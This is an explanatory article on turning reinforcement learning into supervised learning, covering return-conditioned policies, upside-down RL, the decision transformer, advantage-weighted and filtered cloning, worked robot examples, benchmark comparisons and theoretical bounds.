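# Reinforcement learning as supervised learning: return conditioning and advantage weighting

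## How can reinforcement learning be turned into supervised learning?

Reinforcement learning via supervised learning is a family of methods that train an agent to earn reward over many steps, using the same kind of loss that trains a classifier. Reinforcement learning ordinarily works by trial and error: an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Supervised learning starts from examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled with the objects they show. The methods in this family treat recorded actions as the answers. They give the model the consequences of those actions as an extra input (return conditioning), or use the consequences to weight each example (advantage weighting) or to choose which examples to keep.

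The reasons for turning reinforcement learning into supervised learning are mostly practical. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) describe the usual deep reinforcement learning methods as notoriously unstable and sensitive to small implementation choices, while engineers understand supervised learning well and can scale it up.

### Rewards, returns and advantages

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then gives a reward $r_t$, a single number, and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an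 end, and a trajectory is the record of its states, actions and rewards.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The return-to-go counts only from the current step onwards:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

so $R_0$ is the return of the whole episode. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1; the example below leaves them at full size. The aim of reinforcement learning is a policy with the highest expected return.

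Suppose a robot starts in a corridor. It can *pick* up a coin, which earns a reward of 2 and ends the episode, or *walk* to a storeroom, which earns 0. In the storeroom it can *open* a chest, which earns 10, or *leave*, which earns 0, and either action ends the episode. Someone has recorded ten episodes. In five the robot picked up the coin, in three it walked to the storeroom and opened the chest, and in two it walked to the storeroom and left. The policy that generated such data (or the mixture of policies, if there were several) is called the behaviour policy. Here it picks or walks with equal probability, and in the storeroom it opens the chest 60% of the time.

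The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected return-to-go from that state under a given policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return-to-go after taking action $a$ in that state and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. For the robot's behaviour policy, these quantities are as follows.

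| State | Action | Reward now | $Q$ | $V$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | pick | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Corridor | walk | 0 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Storeroom | open | 10 | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Storeroom | leave | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |

Walking on earns a smaller immediate reward than picking up the coin, but it has a higher value because of what the robot sometimes does next.

### Imitation, and what reinforcement learning adds

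Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to get a policy from recorded data, trains a model with parameters $\theta$ to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. For discrete actions the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the data. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each action was taken in each state. A perfect clone of the robot's behaviour policy therefore walks half the time, opens the chest 60% of the time and earns 4 on average, as the original does. An imperfect clone can do worse, because small prediction errors carry the agent into states that the demonstrations rarely cover, where it makes further errors (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

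Cloning is an offline method because it needs no interaction with the environment. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines offline reinforcement learning as a setting where the learner has a fixed set of trajectories from arbitrary policies and cannot explore to collect more. An online learner keeps acting with its latest policy and learns from the results.

To improve on the data, an algorithm has to use the rewards. Policy-gradient methods do so by raising the expected return $J(\theta)$ directly. The simplest of them follows the gradient

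$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_0\Big]$$

which raises the probability of each action in proportion to the return of its episode $\tau$. Apart from the factor $R_0$, this looks a great deal like behaviour cloning. The important difference lies under the expectation sign: the trajectories must come from the current policy, so the data go stale after every update and the agent has to gather more. Single returns are also noisy, and many versions replace them with an advantage estimated by a critic, which is a learned value function.

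Q-learning takes another route. It learns action values, and the agent then picks the action with the highest one. After each observed step from $s$ to $s'$ it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

For the robot, Q-learning finds that opening the chest is worth 10, then passes that value back one step, so walking is also worth 10. The table gives 6 for walking because the behaviour policy often leaves the chest shut. Computing values backwards like this is dynamic programming. It can find a good sequence that the behaviour policy seldom followed. However, the target contains the learner's own estimates, which keep changing during training, and this is one source of the instability.

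Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People compare a language model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often a policy-gradient method, then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

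### The future as an input, a weight or a filter

A serious obstacle to using supervised learning from the start is that reinforcement learning doesn't provide the right answers. A supervised learner gets an error signal because each example comes with the right answer, whereas a reinforcement learner gets only an evaluation of what it did. The robot that picks up the coin finds out that it earned 2, but not that it should have walked on. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) quote what Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich concluded in 2004 about turning a reinforcement learning problem completely into a supervised one: "In general, there is no way to do this."

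One way around the obstacle is to treat each recorded action as an example of how to earn the return that followed it. Picking up the coin is a poor example of how to earn the most here, but a perfect example of how to earn 2. Kumar and colleagues describe actions that led to mediocre returns as optimal supervision for a mediocre policy. Another way is to keep the goal of earning the most and rely on some recorded actions more than others. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) sorts these methods into conditional, filtered and weighted imitation.

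The table compares the three losses with the cloning loss. Each expectation is over the recorded steps. The last two columns give the result for the robot, assuming the model fits its data perfectly.

| Method | Loss | Chance of walking on | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | $-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$ | 50% | 4 |
| Future as input | $-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, R_t)\big]$ | 100% (target return 10) | 10 |
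| Future as weight | $-\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(A(s_t,a_t)/\beta)\, \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$ | 88% ($\beta = 2$) | 9.0 |
| Future as filter | $-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(R_0 \ge c)\, \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$ | 100% ($c = 10$) | 10 |

When the model takes information about the future as an input, it learns to predict the action from the state and the return-to-go that followed. When the agent acts, its user supplies a target return in place of the observed one. For example, if every recorded episode that earned 10 began with walking, a robot given a target return of 10 starts by walking. Kumar and colleagues also tried using the advantage instead of the return, and Emmons and colleagues tried a goal, such as a location in a maze.

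Weighting keeps the policy's inputs unchanged and multiplies each example's loss by an increasing function of its advantage. With $\beta = 2$, an example of walking counts $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times and an example of picking up the coin $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ times, which turns an even split into 88 to 12. A smaller $\beta$ sharpens the preference, and a very large one reduces the method to plain cloning. Exponential weights are always positive, so training still imitates the data. Gammelli and colleagues present a version that uses the advantage itself as the weight, which is negative for a bad action. The loss then falls without limit as the action's probability approaches zero, so training can keep lowering that probability indefinitely.

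Filtered behaviour cloning is a cruder method that discards the trajectories with low returns and imitates the rest. Emmons and colleagues kept the top 10% of trajectories on some benchmarks, and every successful one in mazes where a run either succeeds or fails. We can view the filter as a weight of 0 or 1 on each trajectory. We can also view it as conditioning on whether the episode's return was at least $c$, and discarding the "no" examples because the policy will only ever be conditioned on "yes".

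Inputs and weights are related too. Kumar and colleagues start from a single problem: maximize the expected return while keeping the distribution of trajectories $\tau$ and returns $Z$ close to that of the policy $\mu$ that collected the data. The solution multiplies the probability of each trajectory by the exponential of its return:

$$p^*(\tau, Z) \propto p_\mu(\tau, Z)\, \exp(Z/\beta)$$

Fitting a policy to this distribution directly gives a weighted loss. The distribution can also be split into two factors, $p^*(\tau \mid Z) \propto p_\mu(\tau \mid Z)$ and $p^*(Z) \propto p_\mu(Z)\exp(Z/\beta)$. The first factor has no exponential, so ordinary unweighted imitation can learn it. The exponential affects only the second factor, which determines the choice of target return. To get from trajectories to a policy, the derivation then assumes that the environment responds to an action in the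 same way whatever the eventual return. This assumption is harmless in the robot's corridor, which is deterministic, but it fails in a stochastic environment, where high returns are partly due to luck in how the environment responded.

### From robot arms to transformers and back

The weighted form came first. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted robot arms to learn motor commands without an accurate physical model. Building on a 1997 framework by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, they fitted a policy to the arm's past commands and weighted each one by a positive function of its reward. A simulated arm with three joints needed about two hours of real-time training to follow a figure of eight, and one with seven joints needed about six. The rewards were immediate, so each weight reflected only the quality of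 that command and did not yet account for later rewards.

Several later methods, published in 2019, made the return an input. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed that instead of predicting rewards, an agent should take them as inputs, in commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any stretch of past experience shows how to obey some such command, and by his count a single trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million training examples. Srivastava and colleagues ran the first experiments. They also give a toy example with four states, in which the correct action in the starting state depends on the command. One action is correct for earning 2 in one step or 1 over two steps, and another is correct for earning 1 in one step. Kumar and colleagues presented a closely related algorithm in the same month, and reported that a significant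 gap to the best reinforcement learning methods remained. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, returned to weighting and replaced the return in the exponent with the advantage, which improved results considerably.

Chen and colleagues made the approach popular in 2021 with the decision transformer, which processes returns, states and actions as a sequence, much as a language model processes text. By then, Emmons and colleagues had also got competitive results from a two-layer network, which suggested that the architecture mattered less than it seemed. According to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), the approach had strong early results and then a growing list of limitations.

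Roboticists have recently revived the idea, mostly using advantages instead of returns. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to handle objects, labels each short chunk of movement as positive if a critic estimates its advantage to be above the 70th percentile, and as negative otherwise. It then trains a policy to imitate the movements, with the label as an input. The same approach can be applied to language models. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a reward token placed before a passage indicates how highly it scored.

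A policy conditioned on a target, such as a requested advantage, may largely ignore it. Kumar and colleagues designed their 2019 network to make this harder, but the problem has returned in newer work. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, measured how strongly a plain advantage-conditioned policy responds to the requested advantage on 20 simulated tasks. Changing that advantage from low to high altered the policy's actions less than half as much as changing the random noise from which the policy generates them.

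### One action, a long future

Whichever loss one chooses, each of its terms concerns a single action. When the robot walks on, the term for that step compares one prediction with one recorded move. The move itself earned nothing, so the only evidence that it was a good choice is in the label, which comes from rewards that arrived after later actions. The delay is one step in the corridor, but it can be hundreds of steps in a video game or a long conversation.

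AI researchers call a system myopic if it considers only the immediate step, and far-sighted if it also considers consequences many steps later. Either word can describe the training signal or the trained system, and the two can differ. There are reasons to doubt that these losses simply produce a maximizer of long-run reward. Srivastava and colleagues concede that their method does not formally maximize expected returns. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), when outcomes depend partly on chance, asking for a high return favours actions with a small chance of a very good outcome over actions that are good on average. Yet the robot with a target return of 10 gives up the coin for the chest, even though each term in its loss scored only one move. It is therefore unclear what kind of agent this training produces.

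## How does a policy conditioned on its return learn and act?

A return-conditioned policy learns from finished episodes, in which the reward that followed each action is already on record. The procedure is short:

1. Label every step in the data with its return-to-go.
2. Train a model to predict the recorded action from the state and the label, with an ordinary supervised loss.
3. Choose a target return and give it to the model along with the starting state.
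4. Take the action that the model predicts, or draw one from its predicted probabilities, and observe the reward and the next state.
5. Subtract the reward from the target, and repeat from step 4 until the episode ends.

Training treats all returns alike. A preference for high returns enters only when the user picks the target.

Suppose a robot passes through two rooms. In the first it can take a coin worth 2 or leave it, and in the second it can open a chest worth 3 or pick up a gem worth 1. The behaviour policy takes the coin half the time and opens the chest one time in five, whether or not it took the coin. Twenty episodes in exactly these proportions give the following labels.

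| First room | Second room | Episodes | Label in first room | Label in second room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin (2) | chest (3) | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| coin (2) | gem (1) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| pass (0) | chest (3) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| pass (0) | gem (1) | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The behaviour policy earns 2.4 on average. Suppose the trained robot is given a target return of 5. Both episodes with that label began by taking the coin, so the robot takes it, and subtracting the coin's reward of 2 lowers the target to 3. In the second room, every example with the label 3 opened the chest, so the robot opens it and finishes with a return of 5. Without the subtraction, the robot would have entered the second room with a target of 5, a label that never occurs there.

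Of the ten episodes that earned 3, eight began with the coin, so with a target of 3 the robot takes the coin with probability 0.8 and then picks up the gem. Otherwise it skips the coin and opens the chest. It earns exactly 3 either way. No episode earned 4, so the data don't determine what the robot should do with a target of 4. A neural network will still produce an action by generalizing from the targets it has seen.

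### What unlimited data would teach the policy

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing the cross-entropy turns the policy into the distribution of the behaviour policy's actions, given the state and the return that followed. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, rewrite this distribution with Bayes' rule. If $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $R$ the target return, then

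$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \frac{P_\beta(a, R \mid s)}{P_\beta(R \mid s)} = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(R \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(R \mid s)}$$

The fraction on the right compares how often the return $R$ follows this action with how often it follows from this state overall. In the first room, with a target of 3, the coin gets $0.5 \times 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8$. With a target of 5, it gets $0.5 \times 0.2 / 0.1 = 1$. These match the numbers we found by counting.

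Under this formula, the policy only reweights behaviour that is already in the data. If the behaviour policy never takes an action in some state, $\beta(a \mid s)$ is zero, so no target can make that action more likely. A real network may deviate from this because it has to generalize from limited data.

The term $P_\beta(R \mid s, a)$ is also the probability of earning $R$ if the *behaviour policy* takes over after the action, whereas the agent will go on aiming for $R$. With a target of 3, the robot prefers the coin by four to one because the behaviour policy usually picks up the gem afterwards, even though a robot that keeps following its target will earn 3 by either route.

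The denominator is the return coverage, the probability that the behaviour policy achieves the target return. For a target of 5 it is 0.1, so the robot can learn what to do from only two of the twenty episodes. Coverage partly determines whether asking for a high return produces the best policy, because low coverage leaves few relevant examples. Chance also matters, because the formula gives an action the same credit whether the return came from the action or from luck.

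### Commands and fresh data

Each command in upside-down reinforcement learning consists of a desired return $d^r$ and a desired horizon $d^h$, the number of steps in which to earn it. After each step the agent subtracts the reward from the first number and 1 from the second. Srivastava and colleagues call the model that turns states and commands into actions a behaviour function. With few states and actions, one could estimate it by counting:

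$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded segments that start in $s$, last $d^h$ steps and earn $d^r$, and $N^a$ is the number of those that start with action $a$. In a large environment most of these counts are zero, so a neural network learns the function instead. Other models can learn it too, and *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) allows a random forest, a collection of decision trees.

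Schmidhuber also proposed commands to earn *more than* a certain reward. Many more past segments satisfy such a command than satisfy one to earn an exact amount. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that agents can learn to earn more than, less than or exactly a given return on two simple problems: choosing among six slot machines and balancing a pole on a cart.

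The two-room robot had a fixed set of episodes, but upside-down reinforcement learning can also gather its own. The agent of Srivastava and colleagues starts with random actions and then repeats a loop:

1. Train the behaviour function on a buffer that holds the best episodes so far.
2. Select the episodes with the highest returns, and calculate the mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$ of their returns.
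3. Draw new desired returns at random between $M$ and $M + S$, with the mean length of those episodes as the horizon.
4. Act on these commands and add the resulting episodes to the buffer.

If the best episodes average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the next commanded returns are between 100 and 120. Some new episodes will beat the old ones, partly through generalization and partly through luck, and the commanded returns then rise. The training data also favors high returns, because the buffer keeps the best episodes and drops the rest.

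Feeding the command into an ordinary network alongside the state gave very inconsistent results, so the researchers used layers in which the command multiplies other signals, giving it a stronger effect on the output. Subtracting a negative reward from the desired return raises it, possibly beyond what the agent can still achieve, so the researchers capped it at an estimate of the maximum during evaluation.

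They compared the method with standard algorithms on four simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each. It matched a deep version of Q-learning at landing a spacecraft, though a policy-gradient method with a critic did better. It beat both in a game based on *Doom*. On a swimming task, it beat two of three policy-learning methods and equalled the third. It was much slower than they were to balance a double pendulum, and some runs never managed it. When the researchers postponed all rewards to the last step of the episode, most of the standard algorithms became unstable, slowed greatly or failed, whereas upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance. The trained agent also responded to its commands, with a correlation of about 0.98 between desired and obtained returns on the landing task.

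*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to goals. Its method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, labels each action with a state that the agent reached $h$ steps later, and with $h$ itself. If an agent tries to reach the door but ends up at the window, its actions are still a good demonstration of how to reach the window. Every pair of times in an episode yields an example, so an episode of 50 steps yields over a thousand. The agent then tries for new goals, relabels the resulting episodes and trains on all of them, including the failures.

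It can treat every episode as a success because Ghosh and colleagues define the task as being at the goal when time runs out, with no credit for arriving early, so a roundabout route counts as much as a direct one. They prove that in a deterministic environment, if the data-collecting policy tries every action, the policy that best fits the relabelled data also has the highest probability of reaching its goals. If a learned policy's action probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of that policy's everywhere, its success probability over $T$ steps is lower by at most $\epsilon T$.

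### The decision transformer

The decision transformer uses the same labels with a different model. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes a sequence of tokens and learns how much each should draw on the others. Chen and colleagues turn each episode into the sequence

$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat R_T, s_T, a_T$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go. The sequence contains returns-to-go instead of past rewards because the model's actions should depend on the reward still to come.

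The model's context window holds only the last $K$ steps, which take up $3K$ tokens. Most of the Atari games use $K = 30$, which gives 90 tokens. A learned layer converts each return, state or action into a vector of the same size, and the model adds another vector to mark the time step. A mask prevents each position from using later ones. The model predicts action $a_t$ from its output at the token $s_t$, which can depend on the current return-to-go and state but not on $a_t$ itself. The loss is cross-entropy for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones.

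To act, the model starts from a target return and the first state. After each step the program appends the action, the reduced target and the new state, and drops whatever no longer fits in the window.

Chen and colleagues first tested the model on four Atari games. They trained it on 500,000 steps of recorded play, 1% of the steps a Q-learning agent had gathered during its own training. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is that of a professional gamer. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a version of Q-learning for offline data, designed to keep its value estimates low. The last two columns give the scores of the same transformer without return inputs, trained on all the data or only the best 10%.

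| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Cloning, all data | Cloning, best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

These results were good for such a simple method in 2021, but conditioning on returns made a large difference only in Breakout, where the scores also varied widely between the three runs. In Qbert, plain cloning did slightly better.

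The other main test was D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. In its locomotion tasks, a policy must make a simulated cheetah, hopper or walker run. Each body has one dataset from a mediocre policy, one from the training history of such a policy, and one that mixes mediocre and expert behaviour. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine datasets, against 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for cloning. However, the CQL scores came from an earlier paper that had used a flawed version of the datasets. When Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on the corrected version, it averaged 80.6, higher than the decision transformer.

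Shortening the context window to only the current step lowered Atari scores from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout. This is surprising because each state already included several frames of the game. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier steps help the model identify which of the many policies in the data was acting.

It is less clear that the model needs its earlier *returns*. Consecutive returns-to-go differ by one reward, so the older ones only add a record of rewards the agent has already received. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took all returns out of the sequence and used the latest one to adjust the transformer's output just before it predicts the action. The average over the same nine datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6. Masking the older returns in the original design raised it only to 75.3. The redundant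 tokens therefore did little harm, and most of the gain seems to come from the new way of feeding in the target. Later in the year, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead mixed the returns into the states or the transformer's outputs, which also shortens the sequence by a third.

How closely the model's return matches its target depends on the data. On Pong and two of the locomotion tasks, Chen and colleagues found that the two matched almost perfectly over a wide range of targets. Emmons and colleagues, using a simpler network on the walker's mixed dataset, got a return of about 70 from a target of 100 and about 105 from a target of 110. The network imitated either the mediocre episodes or the expert ones. The datasets may explain the difference, since Chen and colleagues' locomotion data came from training histories, which contain policies of many strengths.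 In practice, users often have to find a good target by trial and error, which is a problem if they chose offline learning to avoid trials.

### Does it need a transformer?

RvS, the method that Emmons and colleagues tested, takes only the current state and a target as input, rather than a sequence. Its network has two hidden layers of 1,024 units. It averaged 71.7 on the nine locomotion datasets, close to the decision transformer's 74.7 and the 74.0 from cloning the best 10% of episodes. To get these results, the researchers had to tune the size of the network and the amount of regularization (measures against overfitting), and the error on held-out data was not a reliable guide to either setting.

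The kind of target mattered more than the architecture. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, the decision transformer averaged 19.8 and RvS with a target return averaged 25.6. With the goal's location as the target, RvS reached 53.5. The comparison favours locations somewhat, because supplying one requires knowing what the reward is for. On locomotion data from random policies, both networks averaged about 4, compared with 10 for CQL.

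In *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) compared the decision transformer with CQL and plain cloning, and concluded that it was substantially better when rewards are sparse or the data are poor. To create sparse rewards, they moved each D4RL episode's whole return to its last step. CQL's average score fell from 83.6 to 40.8, while the decision transformer's fell only from 77.5 to 76.6. This makes sense, because Q-learning now had to pass the reward back through every step, whereas the decision transformer's label for the first step was still the same sum. Plain cloning did better on demonstrations by skilled human operators, succeeding 91% of the time compared with 83% for the decision transformer.

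Plain behaviour cloning is a weak baseline when much of the data is bad. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the sparse-reward experiments and added filtered behaviour cloning. They used the sparse version of D4RL and two tasks from Robomimic, a benchmark in which a simulated arm handles objects. The Robomimic data came from partly trained agents, and an episode earned 1 for success and 0 for failure. The filter kept only the successful episodes on Robomimic and the best 10% of episodes on D4RL. They trained a network with two layers of 512 units to imitate the remaining episodes. They also trained a decision transformer on the filtered data, and ran every method with five random seeds.

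| Method | D4RL, sparse (average score) | Robomimic (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all data | 38.7 | 45% |
| CQL | 40.8 | 30% |
| Decision transformer | 75.4 | 86% |
| Filtered cloning | 78.2 | 89% |
| Decision transformer, filtered data | 72.9 | 91% |

Filtered cloning beat the decision transformer on seven of the nine D4RL datasets and both Robomimic tasks. But in five of the seven D4RL wins, the gap is smaller than the decision transformer's standard deviation. Without one dataset, the hopper's training history, filtered cloning's average lead shrinks from 2.8 points to less than half a point. The two methods therefore seem to perform about equally well, though filtered cloning uses about half as many parameters and a third of the training time.

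On Robomimic, training only on the successes amounts to conditioning on a return of 1, so the two methods should give similar results. With unlimited data, they would learn identical policies.

Chen and colleagues had already noticed that filtered cloning could match their model on D4RL, but objected that finding the best percentage requires trying several in the environment. Omori and colleagues weaken this objection by using 10% throughout. A decision transformer has a similar problem, since someone has to choose its target return.

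Omori and colleagues limit their conclusion to robotic tasks in which the agent receives measurements such as joint positions instead of images. For dense rewards they rely on earlier work, including the D4RL results in which CQL did better. The experiments also gave the transformer little opportunity to benefit from history. On Robomimic its context window was a single step, and in the locomotion tasks the current state contains everything the agent needs.

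The best remaining evidence for the decision transformer is from Atari, where the input is images and the data were scarce. Keeping only the best 10% of an already small dataset left too little to learn from, as the Pong score of 2.5 shows, while the decision transformer could also learn about the game from bad episodes. Bhargava and colleagues raised its average Atari score by a factor of 2.5 by giving it five times as much data. Enlarging the model alone did not improve the score, or even lowered it. With or without a transformer, a return-conditioned policy can also aim for many levels of performance if its data cover them, whereas a filtered clone has only one.

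## When does asking for a high return produce the best policy?

With unlimited data and no randomness, a return-conditioned policy earns exactly the return its user asks for, as long as the behaviour policy sometimes earned that return. The two-room robot did so with targets of 3 and 5. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a more general result that allows a little randomness and bounds how far the policy can fall short of its target.

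### The near-determinism theorem

Consider episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so that no return exceeds $H$. Let $f(s)$ be the target return in state $s$, and let $\pi_f$ be the policy that follows these targets after learning perfectly from unlimited data. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves the target with probability at least $\alpha$.
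- Near-determinism: each action in each state has a normal outcome (a next state and a reward), and the environment deviates from it with probability at most $\epsilon$. The starting state can still vary at random.
- Consistency: after each step, the target falls by the reward received.

If $s_1$ is the starting state and $J(\pi_f)$ is the policy's expected return, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

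Consistency makes the policy's separate choices add up to the right total. With a target of 3, the two-room robot takes the coin with probability $0.5 \times 0.8/0.5$, where 0.8 is the behaviour policy's chance of earning the remaining 1 in the second room. Once there, the robot picks up the gem with probability $0.8 \times 1/0.8$, and the denominator is that same chance again. It cancels when we multiply the two probabilities, because the target fell by exactly the value of the coin. In a longer episode all the intermediate terms cancel in this way. If the dynamics are exactly deterministic and the target is $R$, the probability of a whole sequence of actions that earns $R$ is

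$$P(a_1, \ldots, a_H \mid s_1) = \frac{\prod_t \beta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_\beta(R \mid s_1)}$$

and any sequence that earns something else has probability zero. The policy therefore hits its target every time.

Near-determinism matters because deviations do harm both while the agent acts and in the data. While the agent acts, a deviation can change the rewards directly and can also lead to different actions later. Each effect lowers the expected return by at most $\epsilon H^2$, since an episode contains a deviation with probability at most $\epsilon H$ and can lose at most $H$. In the data, some episodes reached the target only by luck, and the policy imitates them anyway.

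The bound divides $\epsilon$ by $\alpha$ because flukes can make up a larger share of the episodes that reached the target when coverage is low. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 10$, up to 1% of the recorded episodes contain a deviation. If half of all episodes reached the target, at most 2% of those were flukes, but if only 1% reached it, they could all have been flukes.

With the same $\epsilon$ and $H$, a coverage of 0.5 gives a bound of $0.001 \times 4 \times 100 = 0.4$, so a policy with a target of 8 earns at least 7.6 on average. A coverage of 0.01 gives a bound of 10.2, which is useless because returns cannot exceed 10. The guarantee also weakens as episodes get longer. With 100 steps and a coverage of 0.5, the bound is 40 when the maximum return is 100. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use small stochastic examples to show that the bound is tight up to constant factors, and that sometimes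 every choice of target leads to a large loss.

The theorem compares the policy with its target, but we usually want to compare it with the best possible policy, $\pi^*$. Suppose the target is what $\pi^*$ would earn if nothing deviated. The shortfall is then at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 3\right)H^2$$

In an exactly deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero. Given unlimited data, $J(\pi_f) = J(\pi^*)$ if the target in each starting state is the best achievable return, $V^*(s_1)$, and the behaviour policy achieves it with any probability above zero, even one in a million.

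### With limited data

A learner with limited data pays for low coverage even in a deterministic environment. Let $\hat\pi_f$ be the policy it actually learns. Let $L$ be its average error, measured by the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the ideal action probabilities and the learned ones. $C$ is the largest factor by which the ideal policy visits any state more often than the behaviour policy did. If the coverage is at least $\alpha$ in *every* state, and not only at the start, then

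$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \le \frac{C}{\alpha} H^2 \sqrt{2L}$$

The data contain few examples of what to do for a rare return, so the model can be badly wrong about it while its average error stays small. The bound is very pessimistic. With $H = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $C = 2$, the error $L$ would have to be about 0.000003 to guarantee a loss of at most 1. The bound is more useful for seeing how the quantities trade off.

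For $N$ episodes and a finite set of candidate policies, the part of the bound that depends on data shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$. Halving this part takes 16 times as many episodes, as does keeping it the same when coverage is halved. Another part depends on how well the best candidate fits the ideal policy, and more data do not reduce it. In one of the paper's deterministic examples, coverage shrinks exponentially as episodes get longer.

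Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare this with an existing bound for dynamic programming, which requires neither near-deterministic dynamics nor a target return. The data must cover the states and actions of the best policy but needn't contain any episode with a high return. However, the value model must be able to represent the result of every backward update. That condition is less intuitive than the one for supervised learning, where the model only has to fit the action probabilities.

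Later papers extend the theorem. With continuous rewards, an exact return may have probability zero, which makes $\alpha$ zero. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use probability densities instead and allow rewards to vary slightly around their normal values. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar bound for policies given both a target return and a target cost, which requires the data to cover the two targets in combination.

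Upside-down reinforcement learning also trains repeatedly on data from its own latest policy, which the original theorem does not cover. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the policy stays nearly optimal after any finite number of rounds if the environment is close enough to deterministic. For infinitely many rounds, they need extra conditions or a variant that always mixes in some random actions. They assume finite environments and unlimited data. They also construct stochastic environments in which a tiny change in the dynamics greatly changes what the trained policy achieves.

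### Which return to ask for

A policy that earns exactly its target return is of little use if the target is poor. The two-room robot earns 1 when its target is 1, although it could have earned 5. To get the best policy, the user must ask for the best achievable return, but finding that return is normally part of what reinforcement learning is supposed to do. The best achievable return can also differ between starting states, so a single target may be too low for one and impossible for another.

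A target return higher than any in the data has zero coverage, so the theorem no longer applies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this an extrapolation request, because nothing in the training objective constrains how the policy responds. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested such requests on the D4RL locomotion tasks by always asking for an expert's return. RvS, the simple network from the previous section, averaged 64.6 but scored −0.4 on the cheetah's training-history data, slightly worse than random actions.

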